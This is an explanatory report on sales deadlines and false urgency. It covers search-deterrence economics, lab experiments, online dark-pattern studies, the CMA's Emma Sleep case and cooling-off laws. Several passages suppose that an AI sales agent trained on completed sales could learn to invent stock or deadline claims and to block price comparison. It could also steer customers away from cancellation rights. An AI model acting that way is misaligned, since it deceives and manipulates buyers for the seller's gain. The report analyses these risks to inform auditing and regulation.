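Armstrong and Zhou (2013), in *Search Deterrence*, show that a deadline can sway a buyer who never makes a mistake. In their model, the buyer visits a seller and learns how much she likes the product. She knows of an alternative elsewhere, but she has to leave and go to some trouble to find out how good it is.

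Their numerical example, put in pounds, has a phone company selling a handset for £100. Customers value the handset at amounts spread evenly between £0 and £360. Buying from a rival would leave a customer better off by anything from £0 to £360, with every amount equally likely, and finding out how much takes time and effort she values at £20.

Take a customer who values the company's handset at £300, so that buying it would leave her £200 better off. What she does depends on whether she can come back:

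- **The company holds the price.** She risks only £20 by looking. There is a 44% chance that the rival's handset suits her better, and on average looking improves her result by about £36. She therefore looks, and comes back if the rival disappoints her.
- **The offer expires when she leaves.** She would have to settle for whatever the rival offers, which is worth £180 on average, or £160 after the cost of looking. Buying now is worth £200, so she buys.

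The deadline costs her about £16, which is the £36 she would have gained on average by comparing, minus the £20 comparing would have cost. Her reasoning is correct in both cases, and more time to think in the shop would not change her answer.

The same deadline loses the company other customers. Someone who values the handset at £200 would look elsewhere whether or not the offer had a deadline. If the company holds the price, he has a 28% chance of coming back and buying, but if the offer has expired, he can't. In this example the gains and losses cancel out exactly. A deadline would increase sales if high valuations were more common than low ones.

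Softer methods pay better here. The company can charge more to people who come back, or ask for a deposit to hold the price.

| Terms | Buy at once | Leave, then buy | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100, now or later | 6% | 22% | Baseline |
| £100 now, no sale later | 28% | 0% | Same |
| £100 now, £144 later | 20% | 8% | 13% higher |
| £100 now, or £30 deposit and £70 later | 14% | 14% | 13% higher |

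Armstrong and Zhou prove that deposits and buy-now discounts raise profits under fairly mild conditions. In the example, each of the three methods reduces buyers' total benefit by a few per cent.

When the company holds the price, four in five of its sales come from customers who leave and come back. If its software scores every departure as a failure, training would strongly favour the deadline, even though the deadline produces no extra sales.

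A seller can penalize customers for coming back only if it can recognise them. Armstrong and Zhou point out that a supermarket can't do this, but a doorstep seller can, and an online shop may be able to with tracking software. An assistant that customers log in to use could do it easily.

An offer can in effect expire even if the company never announces a deadline. In Armstrong and Zhou's slides, *Exploding offers*, a customer who comes back to buy a handset reveals that she found nothing better. She must prefer it to her alternatives by more than enough to justify the effort of returning, so the company can raise the price a little without losing her. Buyers who foresee the increase have no reason to return at any price, just as if the offer had expired. An assistant that tells a customer to take her time may therefore do little for her unless the company also promises to hold the price.

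When competing sellers all deter comparison, they can end up worse off. Buyers get products that suit them less well and often pay more, according to the published version of Armstrong and Zhou's *Search Deterrence* (2016).

### Four seconds or twelve

Real buyers may respond to deadlines more strongly than Armstrong and Zhou's ideal buyer. Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, tested three possible reasons for this: haste, fear of regret and dislike of risk. They recruited 209 people, mostly students, at the University of East Anglia. Each person did 30 shopping tasks with a budget of 10 points per task and kept whatever they did not spend. The computer picked a few tasks at random for payment, and people earned £10.43 on average.

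In each task, six prices appeared one after another. Five were random amounts between 0 and 10 points. The other was between 0 and 4 points, so it was usually a good deal, and it always appeared among the first three. In half of the tasks, this offer was time-limited. A countdown clock showed that it would last 4 or 12 seconds, after which it disappeared and the next price came up. All other prices stayed available to the end.

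In a typical task, a participant had already seen prices of 2.27 and 4.09 and had three seconds left to accept an offer of 1.75, with three prices still to come. Accepting would earn 8.25 points for certain. Refusing might earn more, but it might also mean paying 2.27.

Some offers were much better than others, so Sugden and colleagues estimated how often people would accept an offer that was exactly as good, on average, as waiting. The estimated rate was 55.1% when people had 4 seconds to decide and 69.1% when they had 12, although the researchers had expected people to accept more often with less time. The University of East Anglia's press release gave this 14-percentage-point difference as 13 per cent.

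One possible explanation was that people accepted the offer just to finish sooner, because the later prices also took longer to appear in the 12-second tasks. Sugden and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in 2018 with 136 people, in which the other prices always appeared at 4-second intervals.

| Time to accept the offer | Accepted, first experiment | Accepted, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
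| 2 seconds | – | 31.6% |
| 4 seconds | 55.1% | 52.3% |
| 8 seconds | – | 55.3% |
| 12 seconds | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 18 seconds | – | 61.1% |

With only 2 seconds, many people apparently ran out of time before deciding, and the computer recorded a refusal. From 4 seconds upwards, people again tended to accept more often when they had more time. The figure for any single time limit is less reliable than the overall trend, so the drop at 18 seconds may not mean much.

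People did not seem to think worse with 4 seconds than with 12. In the first experiment, they chose a price when a lower one was available in only 1.7% of tasks under each time limit. Under both limits, they took into account the price of the offer, the best earlier price and the number of prices still to come. Even with 12 seconds, 63% of acceptances came within the first 4.

To test for regret, Sugden and colleagues showed some people the remaining prices after they accepted an offer and hid those prices from others. If people accept offers to avoid learning that they missed a better one, they should accept more often when accepting keeps the remaining prices hidden. They accepted slightly less often, 59.0% of the time against 64.5%, and the difference could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the rates were almost the same.

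After the shopping tasks, people took a test of risk in which they chose between a certain payment and a lottery, with no time limit. Each pair matched one of their earlier shopping decisions, with the certain payment equal to what they would have earned by accepting the offer and the lottery offering roughly the same odds as refusing it. When the two had the same average payoff, people took the certain payment 57.7% of the time, which shows some dislike of risk even for small sums. In the shopping tasks, they were about as cautious as in this test when they had 4 seconds to accept an offer, and clearly more cautious when they had 12.

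Sugden and colleagues suggest that people who think for longer dwell on the risk, because the offer is in front of them but they have to imagine the alternatives. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and call it a conjecture. They conclude that time-limited offers benefit sellers mainly by preventing comparison, and that people's dislike of risk strengthens the effect. In the press release, Sugden says the main reason is not that "consumers make less rational decisions under time pressure".

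The experiment supports the claim about rational decisions better than the claim about comparison. Cutting the time from 12 seconds to 4 didn't make people accept more offers or choose carelessly. But nobody could see the remaining prices before answering, however long they had, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused if they had seen those prices. Sugden and colleagues reach their conclusion about comparison partly by ruling out haste and regret as explanations.

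Participants also had thirty chances to practise a simple task, with no seller there to rush them. Someone choosing a phone contract every two years has less practice at a more complicated choice.

### What short deadlines do to judgement

Other experiments give less consistent results. Sugden and colleagues describe one by Huck and Wallace in which people bought a product from two computerised shops. When the first shop's offer was good for one visit only, people accepted it more often than an ideal buyer would. Many seemed not to realise that the shop might offer a lower price if they came back, so this misunderstanding, rather than the deadline itself, may explain some of the effect.

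Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang found the opposite when people played both buyers and sellers. Buyers turned down time-limited offers more often than an ideal buyer would have. Those who scored worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to refuse good offers. This suggests that a deadline can impair buyers' judgement and still lose the seller a sale.

Experiments with gambles are relevant because refusing an offer is a gamble. According to Sugden and colleagues' review, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found in 2013 that time pressure did not change people's attitude to risk when they could only gain, but made them more cautious when they might lose. Saqib and Chan also found that time pressure made people more cautious about losses, but in their experiment people took more risks with gains. In a third experiment, Nursimulu and Bossaerts cut the time to choose from five seconds to one,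 which made people more cautious but also made them judge probabilities more accurately.

If these results apply to shopping, how an assistant words an offer could matter as much as the deadline. A customer told she will "lose" a £50 discount may see refusal as a possible loss and become more cautious under pressure. If she thinks of the £50 as a possible gain, the deadline may have no effect, or even make her more willing to look elsewhere. None of these experiments tested sales messages, so this is only a guess.

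Practice also seems to help. In a study by Ibanez, Czermak and Sutter, people with little time to decide stopped searching for a better price sooner, but the effect faded as they got used to the task.

Dolan (2026), in *Time-pressed consumers prefer renting over buying, partly because they overlook the risks*, reports four experiments in which feeling short of time made people keener to rent or share things instead of buying them. They wanted convenience more and were less sensitive to hygiene, safety and liability risks. This supports the idea that hurried people think worse, although feeling short of time in general is different from facing a seller's deadline.

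### Timers in simulated shops

A larger British experiment used products much closer to the phone contract. The charity Citizens Advice reports in *Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* that over 8,000 adults shopped for broadband plans, gym memberships and hotel rooms on realistic copies of websites. They received a lottery entry for each correct choice.

Akesson (2025), in *Understanding the impact of online choice architecture on vulnerable customers*, registered the design in advance. In each shop, participants read about an imaginary person's needs and had to find the cheapest option that met all of them, which he expected to take about three minutes. A banner led to a competitor's site that sold equivalent products without any of the sales practices under test. The plan was to assign about 2,000 people at random to each of four groups:

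1. Ordinary prices, with none of the practices.
2. Reference prices, such as "was £22.99, now £19.99".
3. Reference prices and eye-catching design, such as bold colours or large fonts.
4. Reference prices, eye-catching design and time-bound elements, such as a countdown timer.

Only a comparison of groups 3 and 4 isolates the time-bound elements. If group 4 did worse than group 1, the cause could be the reference prices, the design or the timers.

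Citizens Advice reports that reference prices alone made people less likely to pick the best-value option. Adding eye-catching design and time-bound elements typically made this worse, but the effect varied between markets. The finding covers both additions together, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the time-bound elements.

Even the comparison of groups 3 and 4 would not isolate the effect of urgency, because Citizens Advice counts discounts such as "first 3 months free" as time-bound elements. These discounts make the total cost harder to work out, but they don't necessarily pressure people to decide quickly.

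The reference prices also made people less likely to visit the competitor's site, although they set no deadline and didn't stop anyone from coming back. A shop can therefore discourage comparison by making its own price look like a bargain. Citizens Advice argues that this can harm buyers even when the earlier price is genuine. An assistant could do the same by mentioning that the £32 plan used to cost £40, and a check for urgency claims would miss it.

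People who chose well were less confident in their choice than people who chose badly, even in the group that saw none of the sales practices. So if a company asks customers how confident they are right after a sale, those who chose worst may report the most confidence.

People with poor mental health or little financial security made worse choices to begin with, but reference prices did not harm their choices more than other people's. Some evidence suggested that combining all three practices made them spend longer than others choosing a broadband plan. If so, a sales page with time-bound elements can slow people down, perhaps because they have more to work out.

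### Selling face to face

Researchers know less about how buyers respond to pressure in person. Armstrong and Zhou note that salespeople often make time-limited offers casually in conversation, which makes their use hard to document. Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who joined sales companies to see how they worked.

The sociologist John Bone joined two direct-selling organisations. He described a home improvement company that quoted a regular price and then a lower "first call discount" for customers who signed at once. Its salespeople said they had too many appointments to visit anyone twice. A kitchen company asked undecided customers for £50 "to hold the price". Armstrong and Zhou's model includes both discounts and deposits like these, and the companies gave reasons for them that sounded considerate or practical.

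The psychologist Robert Cialdini joined a company that sold vacuum cleaners door to door. It instructed trainees to tell every family that the trainee had time for only one visit, and that company policy would prevent a later sale even if the family changed its mind. Because trainees were supposed to say this to everyone, a customer couldn't tell from it whether the machine would really be unavailable later.

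People also face this pressure in decisions that matter much more than buying a vacuum cleaner. A 2013 British government review of cosmetic procedures raised concerns about reports that clinics offered discounts to patients who signed a binding contract at the end of their first consultation. Armstrong and Zhou also cite research on American judges who offered law graduates jobs by phone and sometimes withdrew the offer if the graduate did not accept during the call.

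These accounts record what sellers say and what their employers want them to say, but nobody compared the customers with others who had more time, so the accounts don't show how many would have bought without the pressure or how many regretted buying. They are also selective, since a writer who joins a sales company is likely to report its most striking methods. Bone described a saleswoman who burst into tears when she seemed about to lose a sale and said she would be in trouble with her boss, but one case doesn't show how common this was.

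Bone and Cialdini's examples are still useful for testing assistants because they include specific sentences to look for, such as the offer of a "first call discount".

### Buyers who resist

A deadline can also put people off. Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will* describes an experiment in which Ashesh Mukherjee of McGill University set up a charity table on campus and gave anyone who donated a dollar a chocolate that usually cost more than that in shops. People could donate whenever they liked on one day, while on another a countdown clock showed that the offer would end in an hour, then in 30 minutes, then in 10.

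The countdown seemed to attract people at first, but interest dropped at the 30-minute mark. "People thought this was some kind of rip-off," Mukherjee said. He attributes the drop to reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose.

The result, as Delve describes it, may only reflect a crowd that differed between the two days or thinned out over the hour, and a dollar is a very small stake. But this experiment was the first of five by Mukherjee, Seung Yun Lee and Andrew Gershoff, who found that a time limit can eventually do worse than no limit. Mukherjee advises sellers to give buyers back some flexibility, for example by letting them return discounted goods for a short time.

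Buyers may resent a deadline even when they accept the offer. In an experiment by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin that Sugden and colleagues describe, people who accepted an offer could then punish the person who made it. They mostly punished those who had set a deadline. A company that looked only at its sales figures would not notice this resentment until customers acted on it, perhaps by leaving when their contracts ended.

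An agent that loses too many sales by pressuring customers would learn to ease off, but Sugden and colleagues' results suggest that it could still keep them from comparing prices. Their buyers accepted offers most often when they had 12 seconds to decide, which was enough time to think but not enough to see another price. The most profitable agent might likewise be calm, answer every question and never repeat a demand, while making an offer that expires when the customer closes the window.

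### When an assistant makes the offer

Deadlines could be more effective coming from an assistant than from the sellers in these studies, because people may trust the assistant more. Sugden and colleagues' buyers knew exactly how the computer generated the prices, and Mukherjee's passers-by could suspect a trick. Someone who has used an assistant for months to write emails or plan meals may be less suspicious when it says that an offer ends tonight. None of the experiments on deadlines tested whether this kind of trust weakens people's resistance.

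An assistant can also compare offers for the customer, which removes the main reason a deadline works. In Armstrong and Zhou's example, the customer who valued the handset at £300 bought it because she couldn't see the rival's offer in time. If an assistant had found that offer before she had to answer, she could have taken the better of the two, and the deadline would not have mattered. At the same £100 price, the company would have sold to 26% of customers instead of 28%.

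The comparison has to come before the offer ends. Suppose the assistant let the customer look elsewhere for free, but only after she had refused the offer. She would expect £180 from the rival, still less than the £200 from buying now, so she would accept without comparing.

Whether an assistant makes the comparison in time depends partly on whom it works for. A general assistant that the customer chose herself has good reason to show her a rival's prices. The phone company's assistant has less reason to, especially if training rewards it only for the company's sales. It could still compare the company's plans with each other, as the longer reply in the phone example does.

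People in the laboratory experiments also had very little at stake and very little time. They were deciding about a few pounds, a dollar or a lottery entry, while the 24-month contract costs £768. Sugden and colleagues point out that 12 seconds could feel extremely short on a doorstep, where decisions are less simple and repetitive than in their tasks. Their finding that people accepted more often with a little more time can't be extrapolated to a week, because in a week the customer could check how much data she uses, ask a friend about the rival's coverage and find out whether her old handset will last another year.

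To find out which explanation matters more for an assistant, researchers could give customers either a few minutes or a week to accept the same offer, and show half of each group the rivals' prices at the start. If deadlines work mainly by preventing comparison, customers who see those prices should choose about equally well with either deadline. They should still choose badly with only a few minutes if deadlines mainly make people think worse.

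## Urgency claims observed in online shops

Online shops put their urgency claims in writing, so researchers can collect them by the thousand, which nobody can do with a salesperson's remarks on a doorstep. The claims usually take one of four forms:

- A **countdown timer** shows how long a sale or coupon will last, or how long the shop will hold the items in a customer's basket.
- A **limited-time message** announces that an offer will end soon without giving a date.
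- A **low-stock message** tells the customer that only a few items remain.
- A **high-demand message** tells her that a product is popular and may sell out.

Urgency claims can be true. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 15* gives the examples of plane seats and concert tickets, which do run out. To test a timer, a researcher can wait until it reaches zero and reload the page. If the offer is still there, or the clock has restarted, the deadline was false. Stock messages are harder to test because outsiders can't see the warehouse. A researcher can track the number over several days, or read the page's code to find out where it comes from.

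### The first large count

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used both methods. They took a list of the world's most popular websites, used software to pick out the English-language shops, and ran a program called a crawler to look for products. It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shops. On each page, the crawler tried to choose a size or colour, put the item in the basket and go to the checkout, saving the text and taking screenshots on the way. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from 66.

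The crawl produced about 13 million pieces of text. After removing duplicates, the researchers used software to group the remaining 1.3 million pieces by wording. They then searched the groups by hand for dark patterns.

Every four hours for five days, the researchers sent the crawler back to shops with changing messages to find false claims. They joined the screenshots of each timer into a video to see what happened when time ran out. For stock messages, they looked for the source of the number.

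| Form | Messages | Shops | Messages found to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Limited-time message | 88 | 84 | – |
| Low-stock message | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| High-demand message | 47 | 43 | – |

These four forms made up nearly two-thirds of the 1,818 dark patterns in the study. Timers and limited-time messages appeared on about 4% of the shops, and low-stock and high-demand messages on about 5%. Two in five timers were false. On JustFab, for example, an offer stayed valid after its 60-minute countdown ended.

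Stock messages were tested less strictly than timers, which may partly explain why they look far more honest in the table. Mathur and colleagues set aside shops whose stock figures stayed the same between visits, so a shop that permanently displayed "only 3 left" would have passed. Of the 17 shops they caught, 16 lowered the number on a fixed schedule and one picked a random number whenever the page loaded. A shop can also mislead customers without inventing a number. For example, 6pm.com told anyone who chose a sold-out product that they had "just missed it", even if it had sold out days earlier.

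The count of false timers is also a minimum, because a timer with a week left would not reach zero within five days, and a sale that ended on time but returned a week later would have looked genuine.

Mathur and colleagues counted every timer as a dark pattern, including the 236 they did not find to be false. Some of these may have been useful, such as a clock showing how long customers have left to order with free shipping. The researchers acknowledge that opinions differ on such cases.

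The list of shops dates from August 2018, so the figures can't show how common urgency claims are now. A British government study from November 2026, *Online choice architecture mapping*, covers far fewer sellers but includes apps as well as websites. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages* that the researchers made 630 simulated shopping journeys on seven platforms and found an average of 15.7 different design features that can shape buying decisions.

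Those 15.7 features include some that are not dark patterns, such as customer reviews, which appeared on the product page in 96% of journeys, and confirmation that an item had gone into the basket. Claims about a product's popularity were nearly universal. They can resemble high-demand messages, although a shop that calls something a bestseller isn't telling anyone to hurry. Salvador gives no separate figures for timers or low-stock messages.

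Some features varied widely between platforms. Pop-ups and prompts appeared in none of the journeys on one platform and in 87% on another, so they are not essential to selling online. The researchers counted features but did not measure how customers responded or whether anyone was harmed.

### What Emma Sleep admitted

Court documents can reveal more about an urgency claim than a crawler can, because they may include the company's own sales figures. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator that enforces consumer law, began investigating the mattress company Emma Sleep's urgency claims in November 2022 and took the company to court in October 2024, according to the CMA's *Emma Group* case page. Emma settled this part of the case in May 2026, and the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026) contains its admissions.

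Emma advertised a discount every day from 13 January to 31 October 2022 and from 1 December 2022 to 2 March 2024, 750 days in all. It described each discount as a limited-time offer and typically put a countdown timer beside it. When one offer ended, the same offer or a very similar one followed immediately or soon afterwards. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the CMA also believed the timers restarted when a customer reloaded the page, but Emma did not admit this in the order.

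Emma also admitted 55 misleading "High Demand!" messages. On 4 February 2022, one of them told customers that a mattress had been viewed 6,458 times in the past 24 hours. This implied that the mattress might sell out, but Emma sold seven of them that day and had plenty in stock. The number of views may well have been accurate, so a researcher who checked only that number would have found no problem with the message. One version of the website showed such messages after just two visits, while another required 500.

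The judgment from a separate trial in June 2026, about Emma's "was/now" prices, helps to explain the timers. People in Britain buy a mattress about every seven or eight years, usually without urgent need, and often compare prices first. The judge, Richards (2026), found in *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* that many customers could put off buying and that Emma used urgency messages to give them a reason not to wait. He added that he was not ruling that the messages were acceptable. On this account, Emma was using the timers to discourage deliberation.

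A false deadline can be more profitable than a real one. In Armstrong and Zhou's handset example, a real deadline brings no extra sales, but a false one lets the company sell both to customers who are afraid to leave and to those who leave and come back. Suppose customers believe the deadline on their first visit, and those who leave learn later from an advertisement that the handset still costs £100. If everyone who then preferred it came back, the company would sell to about 38% of customers instead of 28%. False deadlines stop working once customers no longer believe them, but people who buy a mattress every seven years have few chances to learn that the deadlines are false.

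It is less clear how many of Emma's customers regretted their purchase. They had 200 nights to return the mattress for a refund, and about three-quarters of the 32,830 customers in the company's figures rated theirs 8 out of 10 or higher. But people can be happy with a mattress and still have missed a better or cheaper one.

### How the regulator separated true from false urgency

The settlement contains detailed rules for future claims. Emma may still use countdown timers, but only if each one meets these conditions:

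- It ends at the same time as the promotion.
- It names the products it applies to and appears only on relevant pages.
- It states what will change when it reaches zero.
- No substantially similar promotion on the same product, or on a similar substitute, follows within 28 days. After a Black Friday sale, the period is 21 days.

The 28-day rule is a stricter test than reloading the page. Suppose a timer on the phone company's website runs out at midnight, the price of the £32 plan rises to £40, and ten days later it returns to £32. A researcher who reloaded the page after midnight would conclude that the deadline was real, but the timer would break Emma's rules.

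Even so, a company could run the same sale every fifth week without breaking the 28-day rule. A customer whose old mattress will last another month would then lose nothing by missing the deadline.

The High Court order's rules for high-demand messages leave more to judgement. Emma must not give customers a false impression that they need to act quickly, and must prominently disclose any conditions or assumptions behind the claim. The order sets no minimum number of views or sales. It defines a high-demand claim to include any phrase implying that customers need to buy quickly, so it would probably cover a message from a chat assistant on Emma's website.

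Emma must also give the CMA data on its products, timers and high-demand messages for the five months from 20 June 2026. The regulator can then compare the claims with the company's records, which Mathur and colleagues could not do.

Emma disputes that it changed only under pressure from the court. In a statement after the July judgment, Emma Sleep (2026) wrote that it began changing its urgency messages in December 2022, within weeks of the CMA's first contact. The high-demand messages it admitted using did end in November 2022. But it also admitted repeating limited-time offers until March 2024, so the early changes can't have solved the whole problem.

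Another mattress company, Simba Sleep, settled with the CMA much sooner. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Simba promised in August 2024 not to use countdown clocks that misled customers into thinking they had to act immediately to get a discount.

The Emma investigation took three and a half years to produce an order on urgency claims, partly because the CMA had to go to court. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and to impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover (CMA, 2026). *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those totals cover all consumer cases, including parking and driving lessons, not just false urgency.

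### Whether testing for sales leads to false urgency

A false timer doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Shops often compare versions of a page by showing each to different visitors and keeping the one that sells more. The CMA's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* cites evidence that businesses test their designs on real customers in this way. Sobolev and Lesic (2022), in *Online Choice Architecture*, cite a test at Microsoft in which slightly different colours increased revenue by $10 million a year.

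Such tests could conceivably produce a false timer without anyone deciding to lie, although the evidence from actual shops points to more deliberate choices. In a hypothetical case, a shop holds a genuine sale that ends on Sunday and shows a timer to half of its 20,000 visitors. It sells to 230 people who saw the timer and 200 who did not, so it adds the timer to every page. On Monday sales drop, so a manager extends the discount for a week and someone resets the clock. After a few months of extensions, the timer no longer shows when the discount will end.

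Mathur and colleagues found false stock figures in 17 shops, including figures that code lowered on a schedule. Eight of the 17 shops used code from outside suppliers. The researchers also identified 22 companies that supplied shops with messages about other customers' activity, and 12 of them offered urgency or scarcity messages as well. One, Insider, advertised a tool to "create a sense of urgency to boost conversions". The developer of such a tool knows how it generates its numbers, but a shopkeeper who installs it may not.

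Emma's internal emails, which concern discounts rather than timers, show the company looking for ways around a restriction. In March 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints about British advertising, ruled that two of Emma's price comparisons were misleading. An employee then wrote that the UK team was "testing different alternatives" and would "continue finding the most aggressive solutions". The CMA argued that Emma had a strategy of deceiving customers about its prices. Richards declined to conclude this, because the emails could also describe an effort to advertise discounts as much as the law allowed. Nobody had cross-examined Emma's founder about the emails.

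Training a sales agent on completed sales resembles this kind of page testing, but it can produce urgency claims with even less human intent. A person has to write "only 3 left" before a shop can test it, whereas a language model can generate the sentence itself in a practice conversation. If the simulated customer then buys, training makes similar sentences more likely. Unless the developers check claims against a stock record, training rewards false claims as much as true ones.

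An agent's false claims would also be harder to find afterwards. Everyone who visits a shop's page may see the same timer, but an agent can word each claim for a single customer, and a crawler that came back four hours later would start a different conversation. Mills, Mills and Sunstein (2025) note in *ManipulationDetect* that tools for auditing manipulative design have been largely manual, which forces a trade-off between time, cost and scale, and they present an AI tool for these audits.

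## What cooling-off laws show about time to reconsider

Regulators who police urgency claims have to investigate one company at a time, which took years in Emma's case. Cooling-off laws instead let the seller press for a decision today but allow the buyer to cancel afterwards without giving a reason. Such laws have existed for more than sixty years, so there is some evidence on whether buyers use the time to reconsider.

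### How the laws work

The first cooling-off laws covered door-to-door sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the American rules to Britain's Hire Purchase Act of 1964. Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, other states followed, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, adopted a national rule in the early 1970s.

Witnesses at the FTC's hearings explained why people bought things they did not want from salesmen who came to their homes. A shopper can end a sales pitch by walking out of the store, but at home the salesman has to be asked to leave, which many people found embarrassing. One witness, Richard Givens, said a salesman could plausibly claim that the discount would be gone if he had to come back, or that he couldn't come back at all. The companies that Bone and Cialdini joined used almost the same lines.

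US federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel a purchase. The FTC's cooling-off rule covers sales away from the seller's usual place of business, and the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 covers many loans secured on the borrower's home. States have added hundreds of laws for particular products, such as gym memberships and dance lessons. The EU's right, set out in the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, is much broader. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as the right to cancel within 14 days for any reason.

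| | US doorstep rule | US home-secured credit | EU right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A sale of $25 or more at the buyer's home, or $130 or more at a temporary location | Credit secured on the borrower's main home | A sale online, by phone or by post, or away from the seller's premises |
| How long it lasts | Three business days | Three business days | 14 days |
| When the clock starts | The sale | The contract, the notice of the right or the required disclosures, whichever comes last | Delivery for goods, the contract for services |
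| Main exemptions | Sales made entirely online, by phone or by post; property, insurance and securities | Loans to buy or build the home | Perishable or made-to-order goods; hotel, car-hire and leisure bookings for fixed dates |

The FTC set the dollar amounts in 2015. In the EU, the right to withdraw lasts up to a year longer if the seller doesn't tell the buyer about it. From 19 June 2026, an amendment adopted in 2023 also requires online sellers to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function, so that buyers don't have to look for an address or a form.

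A customer who accepts the 24-month plan in a chat on the phone company's website would have no federal cooling-off period in the United States. The EU and Britain have similar rules that would let her cancel within 14 days, but she would have to decide before learning much about how the plan suited her.

### The economic case for and against

A right to cancel adds costs to every contract that includes it. The seller has to process returns and can't be sure of the sale until the cancellation period ends, and the buyer may put off using what she bought. In a competitive market these costs end up in the price, so people who never cancel pay for those who do. The law professor Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, cites a German study in which 10% of customers accounted for 40% of withdrawals. He argued in 2011 that the law should grant the right only where it clearly prevents enough bad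 purchases to justify the cost.

**Missing information.** Someone who buys shoes online can't try them on first. A right to return them lets her check whether they fit, and without it she might pay less or not buy at all. However, sellers of good products already have reason to offer returns, since few customers will use them. Emma, for example, offers a 200-night trial on its mattresses. Eidenmüller would therefore only require online sellers to offer a choice between a slightly higher price with a right to cancel and a lower price without one.

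One objection is that buyers may be too optimistic and turn down protection they need. Eidenmüller replies that people tend to overestimate small risks, and that online purchases are usually cheap and frequent enough for buyers to learn from their mistakes. His reply is less convincing for a phone contract that costs £768 and comes up every two years.

Surprise, time pressure or a salesperson who will not leave can push people into contracts they would otherwise refuse. Eidenmüller thinks the right to cancel has to be compulsory in these cases, because a salesperson who can talk a customer into a contract can also talk her into giving up that right.

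He limits this ground to doorstep sales and similar situations, partly because a buyer at home at a computer can reflect calmly. That was a fair description of most online shopping in 2011. An assistant that responds to each hesitation with another request recreates some of the pressure of a doorstep sale, although the customer can still close the window. If the law let online buyers choose between a price with a right to cancel and a price without one, such an assistant could also steer them towards the price without it.

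Buyers can misjudge a contract without any influence from a seller, because they are overoptimistic or give too little weight to the future. The EU gives them a right to cancel timeshares, credit and life insurance, where such mistakes are expensive. Eidenmüller doubts that complexity alone justifies this, because a complex contract is just as hard to understand a week after signing. People may even think harder when they are about to sign than they do afterwards. He suggests that compulsory advice before signing and rules on ending the contract would probably work better for long-term commitments. He still supports the right to cancel these three kinds of contract because they are complicated, their financial consequences can be grave and salespeople often apply pressure.

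Eidenmüller opposes a right to cancel every purchase because it would leave people with little reason to think before they buy. He also notes that people can learn to be more careful from being held to a bad bargain, as long as it isn't ruinous.

His second and third grounds both depend on the buyer's judgement recovering within the period. The right to cancel helps a pressured customer who sees her mistake after three days, but not one who still thinks the vacuum cleaner was a bargain, or who knows it wasn't but never gets round to cancelling.

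### How often people cancel

The cancellation rates that Eidenmüller collected are much higher for distance sales than for doorstep sales. Before Germany had a doorstep law, customers used about 1.8% of the cancellation rights that sellers gave them voluntarily, and a British survey in 2003 put the rate for doorstep sales at around 6%. For distance sales in Germany, the rate rose from 24.2% in 1998 to 35.0% in 2004. In a 2010 survey of 385 German retailers, it ranged from 12.8% for gifts to 28.5% for shoes and clothing.

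People cancel much more often when they've ordered something they can try on than when they've bought from a salesperson at the door. When a parcel arrives, the buyer learns something new, such as whether the shoes fit, and she can send them back without admitting that she was talked into anything. After a doorstep sale, she may have nothing new to go on except second thoughts.

A low cancellation rate doesn't prove that the right is useless. Most doorstep customers may have wanted what they bought, as Eidenmüller suggests. The right may also have made salespeople behave better. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC's hearing that high-pressure selling would be pointless if the purchase still had to make sense to the buyer after mature reflection. If he was right, few people would cancel because few would have been pressured.

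Sovern's survey of American businesses that must offer cooling-off periods casts doubt on whether the right to cancel changes how they sell. The businesses reported that few customers cancelled, and more than four-fifths of those that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. A right that costs sellers almost nothing gives them little reason to change their practices. Sovern concludes that written notices of the right are of little or no value to consumers, and that cancellations are probably too rare to deter bad sales practices even when sellers also mention the right aloud.

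Telling customers in person about their right to cancel seemed to make a difference. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers. Sellers who did both in person were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of their customers cancelled. The result is more persuasive because sellers who volunteer this information might also treat customers better, which would lead to fewer cancellations.

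But Sovern did not randomly assign sellers to speak or stay silent, and the two groups may sell different things. A business with thousands of customers is also more likely to have had at least one cancellation than a business with a dozen. The figures come from sellers, who may misremember or prefer to report satisfied customers. The figures also don't measure how many buyers regretted purchases they kept.

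Some people don't cancel because they don't know they can. In a British study that Eidenmüller cites, 34% of consumers believed they had more rights when buying at a local shop than on their doorstep, although the law said otherwise. An assistant could tell every customer about the right to cancel during the conversation. We don't know whether people would take this in like a spoken notice or skip it like small print.

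### The Deakin study

Knowing about the right to cancel may not be enough, according to a 2016 study from Deakin University. Australian law gave buyers ten business days to cancel most purchases over $100 from sellers who approached them uninvited. During that time, the seller could not take payment or provide services. The seller could deliver goods worth up to $500 immediately, but the buyer could still cancel.

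*Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* (Harrison) reports that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they would still like to opt in. So at least some people who say nothing during a cooling-off period have made no second decision about the purchase.

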